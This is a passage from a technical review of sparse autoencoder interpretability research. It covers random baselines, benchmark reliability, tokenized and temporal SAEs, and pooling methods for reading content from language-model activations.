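| Trained weights, new random embedding at each occurrence | near chance | high throughout |

The trained network's later latents respond to a wider range of tokens, and their labels still predict when they fire. The random networks' latents continue to respond to one token or a few.

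High entropy alone is not evidence of content, since the control had high entropy and no content. A latent for commas, full stops and line breaks could have both high entropy and a good label. Heap and colleagues present entropy as a preliminary measure, but it does show a difference between trained and random networks that the average label score does not capture.

### How token information survives random layers

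A random layer changes the directions that represent tokens without making them inconsistent. Suppose an activation is a combination of a few features from a long list:

x = Dz + ε

The vector z records which features are present, the columns of D hold their directions, and ε is a little noise. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + Wε

The same features are still in z, and only their directions have changed, from D to WD. If each feature is a token, "bank" gets a new direction, which is the same every time the token appears. An SAE can learn that direction about as easily as the original one.

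A transformer also mixes in other tokens through attention, but random mixing may have only a modest effect. If attention gave equal weight to 100 perpendicular vectors of length 1, their average would have a length of 0.1, while the residual stream would carry the current token's own embedding forward unchanged. In practice, attention with re-randomised weights may not weight tokens so evenly.

The mixing does add some information about context. A random network's vector for "bank" would differ slightly depending on whether "river" came before it, so an SAE could in principle learn a latent for "bank" after "river". Some token-in-context latents might therefore appear even when the network is untrained.

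Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks may create sparse structure that their inputs lack. They passed word vectors and unstructured random vectors through a small random network, then trained SAEs on the inputs and on the outputs. For both kinds of vector, the outputs were easier to reconstruct with a sparse code than the inputs. They leave open whether structure preserved from the input or structure created by the network matters more in a full transformer.

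This may be mainly a problem for language. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work by Karvonen and colleagues, who found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from transformers trained on chess games than from random ones. Heap and colleagues point out that a word such as "serendipitous" is both rare and closely tied to a meaning. A useful chess concept such as a fork need not be rare, so a random network has less structure in its input to pass on.

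### Random directions in the SAE

A random network tests whether the language model had to learn anything. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, asked instead how much the SAE has to learn. They kept the trained language model and constrained part of the SAE to random values:

- In the frozen-decoder baseline, the decoder directions are random and fixed, and training adjusts only the encoder and biases.
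- In the soft-frozen baseline, each decoder direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above.
- In the frozen-encoder baseline, the encoder directions are random and fixed, and training adjusts the thresholds and the decoder.

They used three standard tests. The first was the detection test for automatic labels. For the second, they chose the single latent that best separated two classes of text, such as reviews with different sentiments or news on different topics. The third tested causal editing, for example by replacing some of the latents active on "Paris" with their values for "Tokyo". A successful edit makes the model place Paris in Japan while still predicting that people there speak French.

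The headline comparison is 0.87 against 0.90 for the fully trained SAEs on labels, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. These figures come from different baselines. The frozen decoder scored 0.69 on probing, and the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.73 on editing. No single baseline did equally well throughout, as the averages for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B show:

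| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Each test compared the fully trained SAE with five frozen versions, across two SAE types and three layers in two models. The fully trained SAE did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons for one-latent probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Learning therefore usually helps, but often by less than expected if the tests measured how well an SAE had found the model's real features.

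### How random are the baselines?

The soft-frozen decoder is much less random than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of up to 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that starting point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In the absorption example, the "short" latent supplied information about the letter "s" with a cosine of only 0.12. A soft-frozen latent could therefore represent a real feature quite strongly while staying close to its random starting direction.

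Korznikov and colleagues calculate that an arbitrary feature has practically no chance of having a cosine of at least 0.8 with any starting direction. That rules out close alignment but not useful partial alignment. When they raised the minimum cosine to 0.95, which limits alignment to about 0.31, the editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68 and the probing score from 0.66 to 0.64. Both were still surprisingly high for such a tight constraint.

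Both decoder baselines also have fully trained encoders, and labels and probes depend only on when and how strongly a latent fires. A latent with a random decoder direction could still learn to fire on the token "bank", or on the concept of lending institutions. The frozen encoder is therefore the more relevant control for reading content from active latents.

Its results were weaker. Only about 30% of its latents had label scores above 0.7, whereas the fully trained SAE averaged 0.90. It scored 0.64 on one-latent probing, where guessing gives 0.50, so its advantage over guessing was a bit less than two thirds of the trained SAE's. Korznikov and colleagues attribute such results to the number of latents, because some of 73,728 random directions are bound to separate a given pair of classes fairly well.

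The editing test has a different weakness, which is that its score averages the success of the intended change and the preservation of other facts. An intervention that changed nothing would score about 0 on the first and 1 on the second, for an average of 0.5. At layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 16 of Llama 3 8B, nearly all the scores for both trained and frozen SAEs were between 0.48 and 0.53. The baselines match the trained SAEs there mainly because none of them edits well. At layer 12, where editing works, the frozen decoder scored 0.55, much closer to the 0.5 for changing nothing than to the trained SAE's 0.72.

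### A synthetic test with known features

Korznikov and colleagues also ran an experiment on artificial data with known features. They created 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and built each activation from about 20 of them. They then trained four types of SAE, each with 3,200 latents and the correct average number of active latents.

When all features were equally common, a BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only three of the 3,200 features, while a TopK SAE recovered 99.9%. A feature counted as recovered if some decoder direction had a cosine above 0.8 with it. In a second dataset, the most common feature appeared in about one in 16 activations and the rarest in about one in 316,000. All four SAE types explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7–9%, almost entirely the most common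 ones.

The second result is consistent with the argument that squared error favours frequent features. A dictionary could reconstruct activations well and still miss a rare meaning. But the synthetic data may be harder for a sparse autoencoder than a real layer's activations. With 20 random directions of similar strength active in 100 dimensions, the typical interference with another feature is √(20/100), or about 0.45 of that strength. With 160 active in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions, it would be about 0.26.

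Other synthetic results suggest that reconstruction is still informative for comparing SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues tested the same types of SAE on data with more realistic relationships between features. Ranking the eight SAEs by variance explained gave the same order as ranking them by how closely they recovered the true features, except that two neighbours were swapped. Explaining a lot of variance didn't guarantee good recovery, though, since a BatchTopK SAE explained 89% of it with an average best cosine of only 0.49.

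TopK's advantage did not appear in the tests on real activations, where frozen versions again came close to the trained one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the advantage is an artefact of the synthetic setup. That may be right, but if the standard tests can't detect whether an SAE has found the true features, they can't show that TopK failed to find them.

### How small a difference the tests can detect

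A baseline can match a trained SAE because the two are equally good or because the test is too noisy to tell them apart. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, measured the noise by evaluating one SAE, also for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, five times with different random seeds. From the spread, Chanin calculated how far apart two single scores must be before the difference is reliable at the 95% level:

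| Test | Fully trained SAE | Best baseline | Difference | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic labels | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.03 | 0.016 |
| Probing, one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.035 |
| Editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | −0.01 | 0.004 |

The thresholds are only a guide here, because the SAE and some details of the evaluation differ. The label gap looks larger than the noise, so training probably does improve the labels a little. The probing gap is about as large as the noise. Korznikov and colleagues averaged three runs, which should reduce the noise, but they did not find this gap significant either. The editing threshold covers only repeated evaluations of one SAE. Scores for separately trained SAEs had a standard deviation of 0.04 to 0.05, so a difference of 0.01 is too small to distinguish from noise.

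Standard probing, which uses five datasets, doesn't rank similar SAEs consistently. Chanin trained four variants of one design with three random seeds each, and a different variant scored highest on one-latent probing for each seed. A newer version of the test with 113 datasets has a threshold of only 0.004 for one latent, and Chanin found it the most reliable metric in the audit. Running the frozen baselines on it would show more clearly whether trained latents have an advantage.

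One benchmark comes closer to testing whether a dictionary keeps related properties apart. It trains a probe on deliberately biased data, such as data in which all the doctors are men, and then removes the latents most associated with the unwanted property. This could have been useful for testing whether latents separate content from surface form, but when Chanin removed 500 latents, scores got worse as the SAEs trained, which would imply that less training gives a better SAE.

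A test can give consistent scores and still measure the wrong thing. Chanin notes that an arbitrary function of the latents could give the same score every time, and so checks some benchmarks against synthetic data with known features. Label scores and the editing test can't be checked this way because they need real language.

A latent that responds only to the token "bank" could score well on both labels and probing, so high scores don't prove that a latent represents content. Korznikov and colleagues and Heap and colleagues both make clear that a trained dictionary may still have content latents even if a random baseline scores similarly. For example, if 10 of 200 sampled latents responded to meanings and the other 190 to tokens, the average label score could be the same as if all 200 responded to tokens.

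Tests that change the surface form should be harder for random systems to pass, because a fully random network cannot connect an English word for a lender with a Russian one. Running Karne's translation comparison on such a network would show how much of the overlap comes from the shared full stop and how much comes from training.

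## Dictionaries designed to keep token and content apart

Control experiments can show that a dictionary's latents follow tokens, but not why. Training a modified SAE on the same activations can help explain it. If the language model itself merges a word with its context, the modified SAE's latents should merge them too. If the original SAE's training causes the merging, removing the incentive to merge should produce different latents.

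In the earlier example with 10 topics and 20 common words, that incentive was sparsity, because a dictionary of combinations such as "the" in physics used one active latent per token instead of the two needed for separate words and topics. Tokenized SAEs change this count by supplying the word without using any latents. Temporal SAEs add a training incentive for some latents to stay the same from one token to the next. Temporal Feature Analysis first accounts for what earlier tokens can explain and uses sparse latents only for the rest.

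### A stored vector for each token

Dooms and Wilhelm left the encoder of an ordinary SAE unchanged and added one term to the reconstruction:

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec + W_lookup[t]

W_lookup is a table with one learned vector for each token in the vocabulary, and t is the current token. In the example, the table could hold the 20 word directions, so the latents would only have to reconstruct the topic. Ten topic latents would be enough, with one active per token, and latents for combinations of topic and word would no longer reduce the number of active latents.

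Each table entry starts as half the vector the model produces for that token alone. The table learns up to 100 times faster than the rest of the SAE, because training updates an entry only when its token occurs.

The main comparison used layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with 12,288 latents and about 300 million training tokens. Tokenized SAEs reconstructed the activations as well as ordinary SAEs with about 25% fewer active latents, which would mean 30 instead of 40. Across layers 5 to 11, they also reached the ordinary SAEs' final error 6 to 10 times faster.

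One fixed vector per token can therefore replace roughly a quarter of the active latents. This is good evidence that ordinary dictionaries use many of their active latents to represent the current token. However, the comparison isn't perfectly matched, because GPT-2's table of token vectors has about 38.6 million learned values, twice as many as the encoder and decoder of these SAEs combined. An ordinary SAE with the same total number of learned values could have had three times as many latents, which might have removed some of the gain.

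The table grows with the model's vocabulary. For Gemma 2 2B, it would need about 590 million entries, nearly eight times as many as an SAE with 16,384 latents. Dooms and Wilhelm suggest storing vectors only for the most common tokens.

### Results in a larger model

Dooms and Wilhelm repeated the experiment on Pythia 1.4B with TopK SAEs and 50 active latents per token. They replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measured how much this raised the model's prediction loss, as a share of its original loss:

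| Layer | Ordinary TopK | Tokenized TopK | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 7.6% | 4.5% | 41% |
| 16 | 8.1% | 5.5% | 32% |
| 20 | 15.5% | 12.1% | 22% |

The advantage shrinks in later layers, as expected if activations there depend more on context, but it is still substantial at layer 20 of this 24-layer model.

These SAEs trained on only 70 million tokens, less than a quarter of the amount used for GPT-2. Short training favours the tokenized version because it learns faster. Dooms and Wilhelm report that the ordinary SAEs showed no sign of catching up, but measuring the lasting advantage would require a full training run.

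### What the remaining latents respond to

When Dooms and Wilhelm fed single tokens into the tokenized SAEs, fewer than 5% of latents activated on any of them. A TopK SAE trained in the same way had encoder directions much more similar to single-token vectors than the tokenized SAEs did. This is a better comparison than the 76% they found in the public GPT-2 SAE, because that SAE is twice as wide and the 76% seems to include weaker activations.

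The design makes a low count likely. The table already supplies most of the vector for a token on its own, so a latent that also fired on it would usually add error. A latent for "bank" in texts about rivers would also pass this test, because it wouldn't need to fire on "bank" alone. The fall below 5% shows that the table has replaced plain token latents, but the remaining ones could still be token-in-context latents.

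Many latents in a tokenized dictionary apparently still respond to short sequences of tokens. Dooms and Wilhelm list about 25 latents from the beginning of one such dictionary, and only one, for movie storylines, has an overall theme. Others respond to parts of words, to pairs such as "shown that" and "found that", or to a number followed by "feet" or "meters". Another, which they picked out as interesting, responds to short phrases about credit and banks. They suggest extending the lookup table from single tokens to common sequences, which would remove more of these latents but require a far larger table.

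They also rated 20 latents from each of five dictionaries without knowing which was which. Complexity runs from 1 for single tokens to 5 for deep meaning, and consistency from 1 for no visible pattern to 5 for no exceptions:

| Dictionary, GPT-2 small, layer 8 | Complexity | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.1 | 3.6 |
| ReLU with table | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| TopK | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| TopK with table | 3.0 | 4.2 |
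| Public ReLU SAE | 2.5 | 4.1 |

The tokenized latents look more complex than those from the matched SAEs, but only slightly more so than those from the public SAE, which has no table. If individual scores had a standard deviation of about 1.3, the gap of 1.3 between the tokenized and matched TopK SAEs would be about three standard errors, while the gap of 0.5 between the tokenized TopK SAE and the public SAE would be only about one. Dooms and Wilhelm describe the ratings as preliminary.

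Another problem with the ReLU result is that the tokenized SAE's table failed to learn in the main comparison because of "human error". If the raters used the same SAE, its higher score can't be due to a learned table, although a table left at its starting values would still supply part of each token's vector.

### When the table stores content

The encoder still receives the full activation, including the part that the table reconstructs, so a latent can use the token as evidence, as the "Golden Gate Bridge" latents did. That may be useful, since a token often indicates a meaning.

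The greater risk is that the table stores some of the content that the latents should represent. Suppose "bank" refers to finance in 90% of its occurrences and to rivers in 10%, and the activation is the sum of a word direction w and a meaning direction, u for finance or r for rivers. If the table stores only w, every occurrence needs one active latent for its meaning. If it stores w + u, the financial occurrences need no latents, and the river occurrences can use one latent that adds r and subtracts u. The average number of active latents therefore falls from 1 to 0.1.

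Sparsity therefore favours a table that includes each word's usual meaning. The same would happen with "lender", whose meaning hardly varies. Someone reading only the latents might then find nothing about finance on either word, although the reconstruction contains that information. Adding the table entry to the readout would recover it, but each token's entry is a single dense vector with no labelled parts.

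Dooms and Wilhelm did not test for this. Their results support the imbalance argument, but separating out the token's vector is different from separating out its identity, because the vector can also contain the token's usual meaning.

### Rewarding latents that stay the same

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, start from an assumption about language. They expect meaning to stay fairly constant across neighbouring tokens, while grammar and word choice change quickly. Their SAE therefore has a high-level group with 20% of the latents and a low-level group with the rest, and its loss is

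L = ‖x − x̂_high‖² + ‖x − x̂_all‖² + αC

The reconstruction x̂_high uses only the high-level latents, while x̂_all uses both groups. The term C encourages the high-level latents to be stable. For a batch of N texts, let zᵢ be the high-level activations at a token in text i, and let z′ᵢ be those at the token before it. With s for cosine similarity, half of C is

−(1/N) Σᵢ log[exp s(zᵢ, z′ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp s(zᵢ, z′ⱼ)]

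The other half of the loss swaps z and z′. This contrastive loss falls when neighbouring tokens activate similar high-level latents and tokens from different texts activate different ones. Without the comparison to other texts, latents that never changed would get a perfect score.

In the word-and-topic example, a topic latent in the high-level group would be equally active on neighbouring tokens, giving a similarity of 1. If each latent instead stood for a combination of word and topic, the active latent would change with every new word and the similarity would be 0. The contrastive term therefore favours the separate code, even though that code needs more active latents.

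Without the contrastive term C, the design is a Matryoshka SAE, so a Matryoshka SAE with the same 20–80 split is a good control for that term. Matryoshka SAEs train nested dictionaries of increasing size. The smallest has to reconstruct the activation alone, which encourages it to learn general latents. Bhalla and colleagues trained both designs, as well as BatchTopK SAEs, on layer 8 of Pythia 160M and layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. All had about 16,000 latents, with 20 active per token on average.

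The results for Gemma were:

| SAE | Variance explained | Label score | Change in high-level latents | Change in low-level latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Matryoshka | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| BatchTopK | 0.76 | 0.83 | no groups | no groups |

The last two columns show the largest change in each latent between neighbouring tokens, relative to the change in the model's activation. The contrastive loss made the high-level latents more stable while barely worsening reconstruction. The label scores did not change, which fits the earlier evidence that such scores can't be used to tell whether latents represent content.

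### Topic, question and part of speech

To find out what the stable latents represent, Bhalla and colleagues used MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as European history and medicine. They gave each of the last 20 tokens in every question three labels: the question's subject to represent topic, the question's identity to represent context, and the token's part of speech to represent grammar.

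They then used t-SNE, a method that places similar vectors close together on a flat map. The high-level latents clustered by topic and question, while the low-level latents and the Matryoshka SAE's latents clustered mainly by part of speech. Such maps can exaggerate clusters, so probes are a better test. Probes on 1 to 20 latents identified topic and question much better with the Temporal SAE than with the ordinary SAEs, and part of speech about as well. The pattern was the same on two other text collections.

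These dictionaries used the same activations as ordinary SAEs, but a different training loss made the topic easier to read from a few latents. Part of the mixing in ordinary SAEs therefore comes from how they divide up the activation.

The separation works mainly in one direction. Topic is easier to read from the high-level group, but Bhalla and colleagues found part-of-speech information equally in both groups. They attribute this to the Matryoshka part of the loss, which requires the high-level group alone to reconstruct each token, so leaving out token information would increase the error.

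One latent is labeled "words related to Colorado or colon", two words that share little besides their first four letters. Its number in the dictionary suggests that it belongs to the high-level group. If so, it seems to respond to spelling even though it was trained to follow slowly changing information.

Changes to the training show what the stability term favours. This table gives the change in accuracy of probes on five latents in Pythia 160M, relative to the standard Temporal SAE:

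| Change | Topic | Question | Part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with a random token up to about 25 places earlier | −0.02 | +0.11 | −0.10 |
| Put half of the latents in the high-level group | +0.02 | +0.09 | −0.08 |
| Put 10% of the latents in the high-level group | −0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| Pull neighbours together without comparing other texts | −0.07 | −0.10 | +0.01 |

Requiring stability over a longer distance made the latents better at identifying the question, but not its topic. This is expected because the loss rewards anything that stays constant within a text and differs from other texts. Two medical questions share a topic, but the loss encourages the SAE to distinguish them.

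### Independent tests of Temporal SAEs

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, retrained Temporal SAEs on the same two models and layers. For Gemma, the change was 0.10 in the high-level group and 0.15 in the low-level group, the same as in the original results. For Pythia, the high-level group was less stable than the low-level group, at 0.18 compared with 0.11, whereas the original figures were 0.09 and 0.17. The new figures are close to the original pair in reverse, so the columns may have been swapped. If they weren't, the Pythia result doesn't replicate.

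They also measured how long the information in a latent lasts. For a latent with decoder direction d, they took the projection of the model's activation onto d, both when the latent fires and τ tokens later:

R(τ) = (average τ tokens after firing − overall average) / (average when firing − overall average)

If a latent averages 1 overall, 5 when it fires, and 3 ten tokens later, R(10) is 0.5. By this measure, the two groups of the Temporal SAE were not clearly separated. The standard loss compares only neighbouring tokens, so a latent can be stable from one token to the next without lasting over a longer stretch.

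Luo and colleagues also applied this measure to ordinary SAEs. After a latent fires, the model's activation often stays aligned with the latent's direction for many tokens, even though the SAE has no mechanism to track this. The alignment faded faster when they joined sentences from different documents, so some of it depends on the text continuing with the same subject. An ordinary latent may stop firing while the information it represents remains in the activation at a lower level.

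Their own design learns how long each latent should last. It replaces the activation a of each latent with a running average h:

h_t = λh_{t−1} + (1 − λ)a_t

Each latent has its own learned λ. With λ = 0, the latent depends only on the current token, and with λ = 0.99 it averages over roughly the last hundred tokens. When Luo and colleagues joined questions from different subjects, a probe on the slowest latents identified the current subject nearly as well as a probe on latents chosen using the subject labels.

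This supports the idea that slow latents help identify a topic. But averaging a latent over a hundred tokens also combines evidence from a hundred words, so a slow latent can identify the subject without representing it at any single token. The fastest latents fired more often than expected on nouns, and the slowest on punctuation and conjunctions, which resembles Bricken and colleagues' context-specific latents for full stops.

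Wang and colleagues tested Temporal SAEs on a harder task, using layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B. They took passages in which a writer abandons one approach and tries another, and removed the usual cue words. The Temporal SAE and an ordinary BatchTopK SAE each detected fewer than 5% of these passages. An SAE trained on averages over chunks of text detected 66%, so the activations contained the information, but the Temporal SAE's contrastive loss did not make it accessible.

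The Temporal SAE did better at matching two passages from the same document that share few words. The correct match was in its top five 64.1% of the time, the best result of any SAE trained on single tokens. Topic, style and source can all help with that task, whereas detecting a change of plan requires understanding what the passage says.

### Do ordinary SAEs assume that tokens are independent?

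Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, make a more general criticism of ordinary SAEs. An SAE's loss can be read as a statistical model in which the reconstruction error measures how well the latents fit the data, and the sparsity penalty R expresses what one expected before seeing the data. Because the loss adds up a separate penalty for each token, the implied expectation is

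P(z₁, …, z_T) ∝ Π_t exp(−λR(z_t))

This is a product of identical terms, one for each token position. It implies that the latents at one token are independent of those at the next, and that the number of active latents should be about the same early and late in a text.

Lubana and colleagues found that language model activations vary along more dimensions as a text goes on. In two models, a combination of the activations at the previous 500 tokens could explain up to 80% of the variance at a token. For comparison, 500 unrelated vectors in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions would explain about 22% of a random vector.

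The criticism is right about the loss, but the implied expectation is only half of the model, which must also reconstruct the activations. If two neighbouring activations both contain a finance direction, an ordinary SAE can activate the same finance latent on both, because that helps to reconstruct them. The independence assumption matters when several codes reconstruct the activations equally well. In the word-and-topic example, an ordinary loss does not reward stability over time, so the penalty on active latents determines which code the SAE uses.

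The assumption about the number of active latents applies most strictly to TopK, since BatchTopK can use more latents late in a text.

Lubana and colleagues also prove that an SAE can break up a continuous structure if it can use too few latents at a time. If the activations near some point vary in ten independent ways and the SAE can use only five latents at a time, it can keep its error low only by using different sets of latents for points that are very close together. A gradual change in the story could then look like one group of concepts switching off and another switching on.

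### Removing what earlier tokens explain

Temporal Feature Analysis, the alternative that Lubana and colleagues propose, divides each activation into a predictable part and a novel part:

x_t ≈ D(z_pred + z_novel)

Both parts use the same dictionary D. An attention layer computes z_pred as a weighted mixture of the codes at earlier tokens. An ordinary TopK or BatchTopK encoder computes z_novel from the remainder, x_t − Dz_pred. The sparsity limit applies only to the novel part. The method still assumes that novel parts are independent over time, an assumption its developers acknowledge may be wrong.

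"Predictable" is a slightly misleading name, because the current activation determines how much weight each earlier token gets. Suppose "bank" appears twice in a paragraph. At the second occurrence, the attention layer could give most of the weight to the first and copy much of its code. The predictable part would then include the identity of the current token, even though the second "bank" could not have been predicted from the text before it.

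After training on a billion tokens, the method explained 79% of the variance in a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B on web text, the same as a BatchTopK SAE. Luo and colleagues trained the method themselves with a budget of 20 active latents and found that it reconstructed less accurately than their own SAE, even though the method's attention layer adds about a billion parameters.

On web text, the predictable part accounts for about 80% of the length of the reconstruction but by itself explains only 17% of the variance. One reason may be that it includes a component that all activations share, which makes a vector longer without distinguishing it from others. The novel part alone explains 66% of the variance, so it contains most of what distinguishes one token's activation from another's.

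Lubana and colleagues next separated the activations into slow and fast components by frequency, as one might separate the bass from the treble in a recording. They compared these components with the codes from each method, using a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and is high when two sets of vectors have the same pattern of similarities between tokens:

| Code | Similarity to slow component | Similarity to fast component |
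|---|---|---|
| ReLU SAE | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| TopK SAE | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| Predictable part | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Novel part | 0.19 | 0.75 |

This is the clearest evidence that ordinary SAEs favour fast information. It also shows that they keep some slow information, since they are about twice as similar to the slow component as the novel part is.

### Stories, ambiguous sentences and conversations

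To test whether the predictable codes follow meaning, Lubana and colleagues had GPT-5 write 50 stories with clear boundaries between events. Two tokens had much more similar predictable codes if they belonged to the same event. Ordinary SAE codes showed little difference. In another story, clustering the ordinary SAE codes mostly grouped tokens by word, so occurrences of "and" ended up together.

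The predictable part is a mixture of earlier codes, so neighbouring tokens will often have similar mixtures whatever the text means. Tokens in the same event are also closer together on average than tokens in different events. The finding would be stronger if the comparison used equally spaced pairs, such as two tokens ten places apart within one event and two tokens ten places apart across an event boundary.

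A second experiment used sentences such as "The old man the boat", in which "man" is a verb but first looks like a noun. Lubana and colleagues compared 50 such sentences with unambiguous versions such as "The sailors man the boat". Between the two versions, the similarities among the subject, verb and object codes barely changed for the predictable part but changed a lot for ordinary SAEs.

They conclude that the predictable part reflects the correct reading. That seems too strong, because a code that represented only the sentence's general topic would also stay the same. GPT-style models also can't interpret "man" using "the boat", which comes later.

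On 1,000 conversations between users and an assistant, the codes from the predictable part separated the two speakers and changed smoothly from the beginning of the conversation to the end. The predictable part therefore also tracks position, which a content code should leave out.

The predictable part is also hard to interpret. It has no sparsity limit, so many latents can be active at once, and the usual labelling methods suit only the novel part. In a layer about 81% of the way through a Llama model, the novel part came to account for most of the reconstruction. Lubana and colleagues suggest that the model discards context at this depth that is no longer needed to predict the next token. If so, ordinary SAEs may suit late layers better than middle ones.

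### Does content change slowly?

Temporal SAEs and Temporal Feature Analysis both use speed of change to tell content from surface form. Speed and content are different properties, however, and all four combinations occur:

| | Changes slowly | Changes quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Content | the topic, the current event in a story | a negation, a new name, a change of plan |
| Not content | language, formality, speaker, position | the current token, its part of speech |

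The method works well when a text contains mainly the first and last kinds of information, as in telling subjects apart from parts of speech on MMLU. It should fail on the other two kinds.

Language is an obvious case. A latent for French would be active throughout a French text and inactive in most other texts in the batch, so the contrastive loss would reward it strongly. Andrylie and colleagues found such latents even in ordinary SAEs, and *LangFIR* (2026) searches for them to steer a model towards a chosen language. They are useful, but they indicate a text's language rather than its meaning.

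Style can persist in the same way. Bhalla and colleagues applied their Temporal SAE to pairs of chatbot responses, one preferred by human raters and one rejected. Some latents that were more active on the rejected responses had relevant labels, such as "crime and malicious activities". Others, such as "legal and formal language" and "transition words and phrases", mostly tracked response length, which averaged 49 tokens for rejected responses and 38 for preferred ones. Another latent in the top 15 was labeled "the word the".

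Bhalla and colleagues reasonably present the length pattern as a useful discovery about the dataset. But a stable latent for formality is no more useful than an unstable one to someone who wants to know the content of the responses.

When Bhalla and colleagues joined passages on unrelated subjects, some latents that fired on one passage kept firing in the next. They suggest that the language model retains the earlier context and that the SAE correctly reflects this. If so, an active biology latent indicates that the text has discussed biology, but the current sentence may be about something else.

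Quickly changing content presents the opposite problem. Consider a committee that votes to reject a budget. Suppose four high-level latents for committees and budgets are active at 1 throughout the sentence, and a fifth, for rejection, is active at 1 only on "reject". The similarity between that token and its neighbours is then

4/(√5 × √4) ≈ 0.89

Without the fifth latent it would be 1. The contrastive loss therefore favors moving rejection into the low-level group, where nothing rewards keeping it separate from the word. The latent could instead stay active for the rest of the sentence, which would be more useful. Activations often stay aligned with a latent's direction after it fires, which suggests that this is sometimes possible.

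Temporal Feature Analysis puts new content in the novel part by design. Lubana and colleagues show latents from that part labelled "Optimism", "Manipulation" and "University", which all sound like content. Keeping only the slow part would discard these latents.

This matters for the study of reasoning, where a single step can change the conclusion. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) uses Temporal SAEs to study how training affects a model's reasoning, because reasoning extends over many tokens. A whole argument does, but abandoning a plan may take only a few words, and the test by Wang and colleagues suggests that a Temporal SAE can miss it. A compliance team would face the same difficulty. They could use a stable latent to identify a long document as being about mortgages, but the evidence of fraud might be one clause saying that the applicant's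 employer doesn't exist.

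## Reading the content of a whole passage from token-level latents

A compliance team has to judge whole documents, but an ordinary SAE gives a separate list of active latents for each token. With 50 active latents per token, a 1,000-token report produces 50,000 activations, which the team has to combine to work out what the report is about. The method of combining them, called pooling, affects which latents stand out and can compensate for some failures of individual latents.

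### Pooling rules

Let f_t be a latent's activation at token t of a text with n tokens. The common rules are:

- Max pooling takes the largest f_t.
- Sum pooling adds up all the f_t.
- Mean pooling divides that sum by n.
- Last-token pooling takes f_n and ignores the rest.

Suppose an SAE has three latents and reads "The lender refused the loan", with these invented activations:

| Latent | The | lender | refused | the | loan | Max | Sum | Mean | Last |
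|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token latent for "the" | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Lending | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 1.2 | 3 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 1.0 | 0 |

The strongest latent is refusal under max pooling, "the" under sum or mean pooling, and lending under last-token pooling.

Max, sum and mean pooling discard position and word order, so shuffling the five columns would not change the results. If the latents respond only to words, "The lender sued the borrower" and "The borrower sued the lender" get the same pooled values. These methods can't undo the effect of position on the activations, such as when a latent drops out late in a document because more latents compete there. Last-token pooling uses only the activations at the last token. In a GPT-style model these can reflect the whole text, but the token may be just a full stop, as it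 probably was in Karne's comparison of languages.

If the passage and its activations were repeated, the sum would double, but the mean and maximum would stay the same. Adding 20 unrelated tokens would cut the mean for lending to a fifth. Max pooling is more prone to error on long texts because each token is another chance for a latent to fire wrongly. A latent that fires wrongly on one token in 1,000 would do so at least once in about 10% of 100-token texts and 86% of 2,000-token texts.

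This matters for *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which max-pools the latents of a Llama model and then treats each one as present or absent in a document. When the paper compares how often a latent occurs in two datasets, it requires the latent to be active on more than one token, which would reduce the 86% to about 59%.

No pooling rule is best for every purpose. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), which used concept vectors and probes rather than SAEs, found last-token pooling best for detecting environmental content and max pooling best for social and governance content. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) found by inspection that sums described a turn in a conversation much more reliably than maxima did.

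*Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) describes a variant that keeps only the N strongest latents on each token before summing. This could remove content. For example, if "bank" activates a token-identity latent at 10 and a finance latent at 6, keeping only the strongest latent discards the finance latent.

### How pooling helps latents tied to tokens

In the earlier example with 20 common words and 10 topics, a latent for "the" in physics covered only 5% of physics tokens. In a physics passage of 100 tokens, however, it would fire at least once with probability

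1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.994

After max pooling, this latent therefore indicates physics nearly as well as one that fires on every token. A passage's topic can be easy to read even if the dictionary has no latent that represents the topic itself.

This works because common words occur in almost every passage. It doesn't help when the passage lacks the word that activates a latent. A latent for "lender" will not fire on a text that uses only "creditor", however long the text is.

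### Ranking documents by their latents

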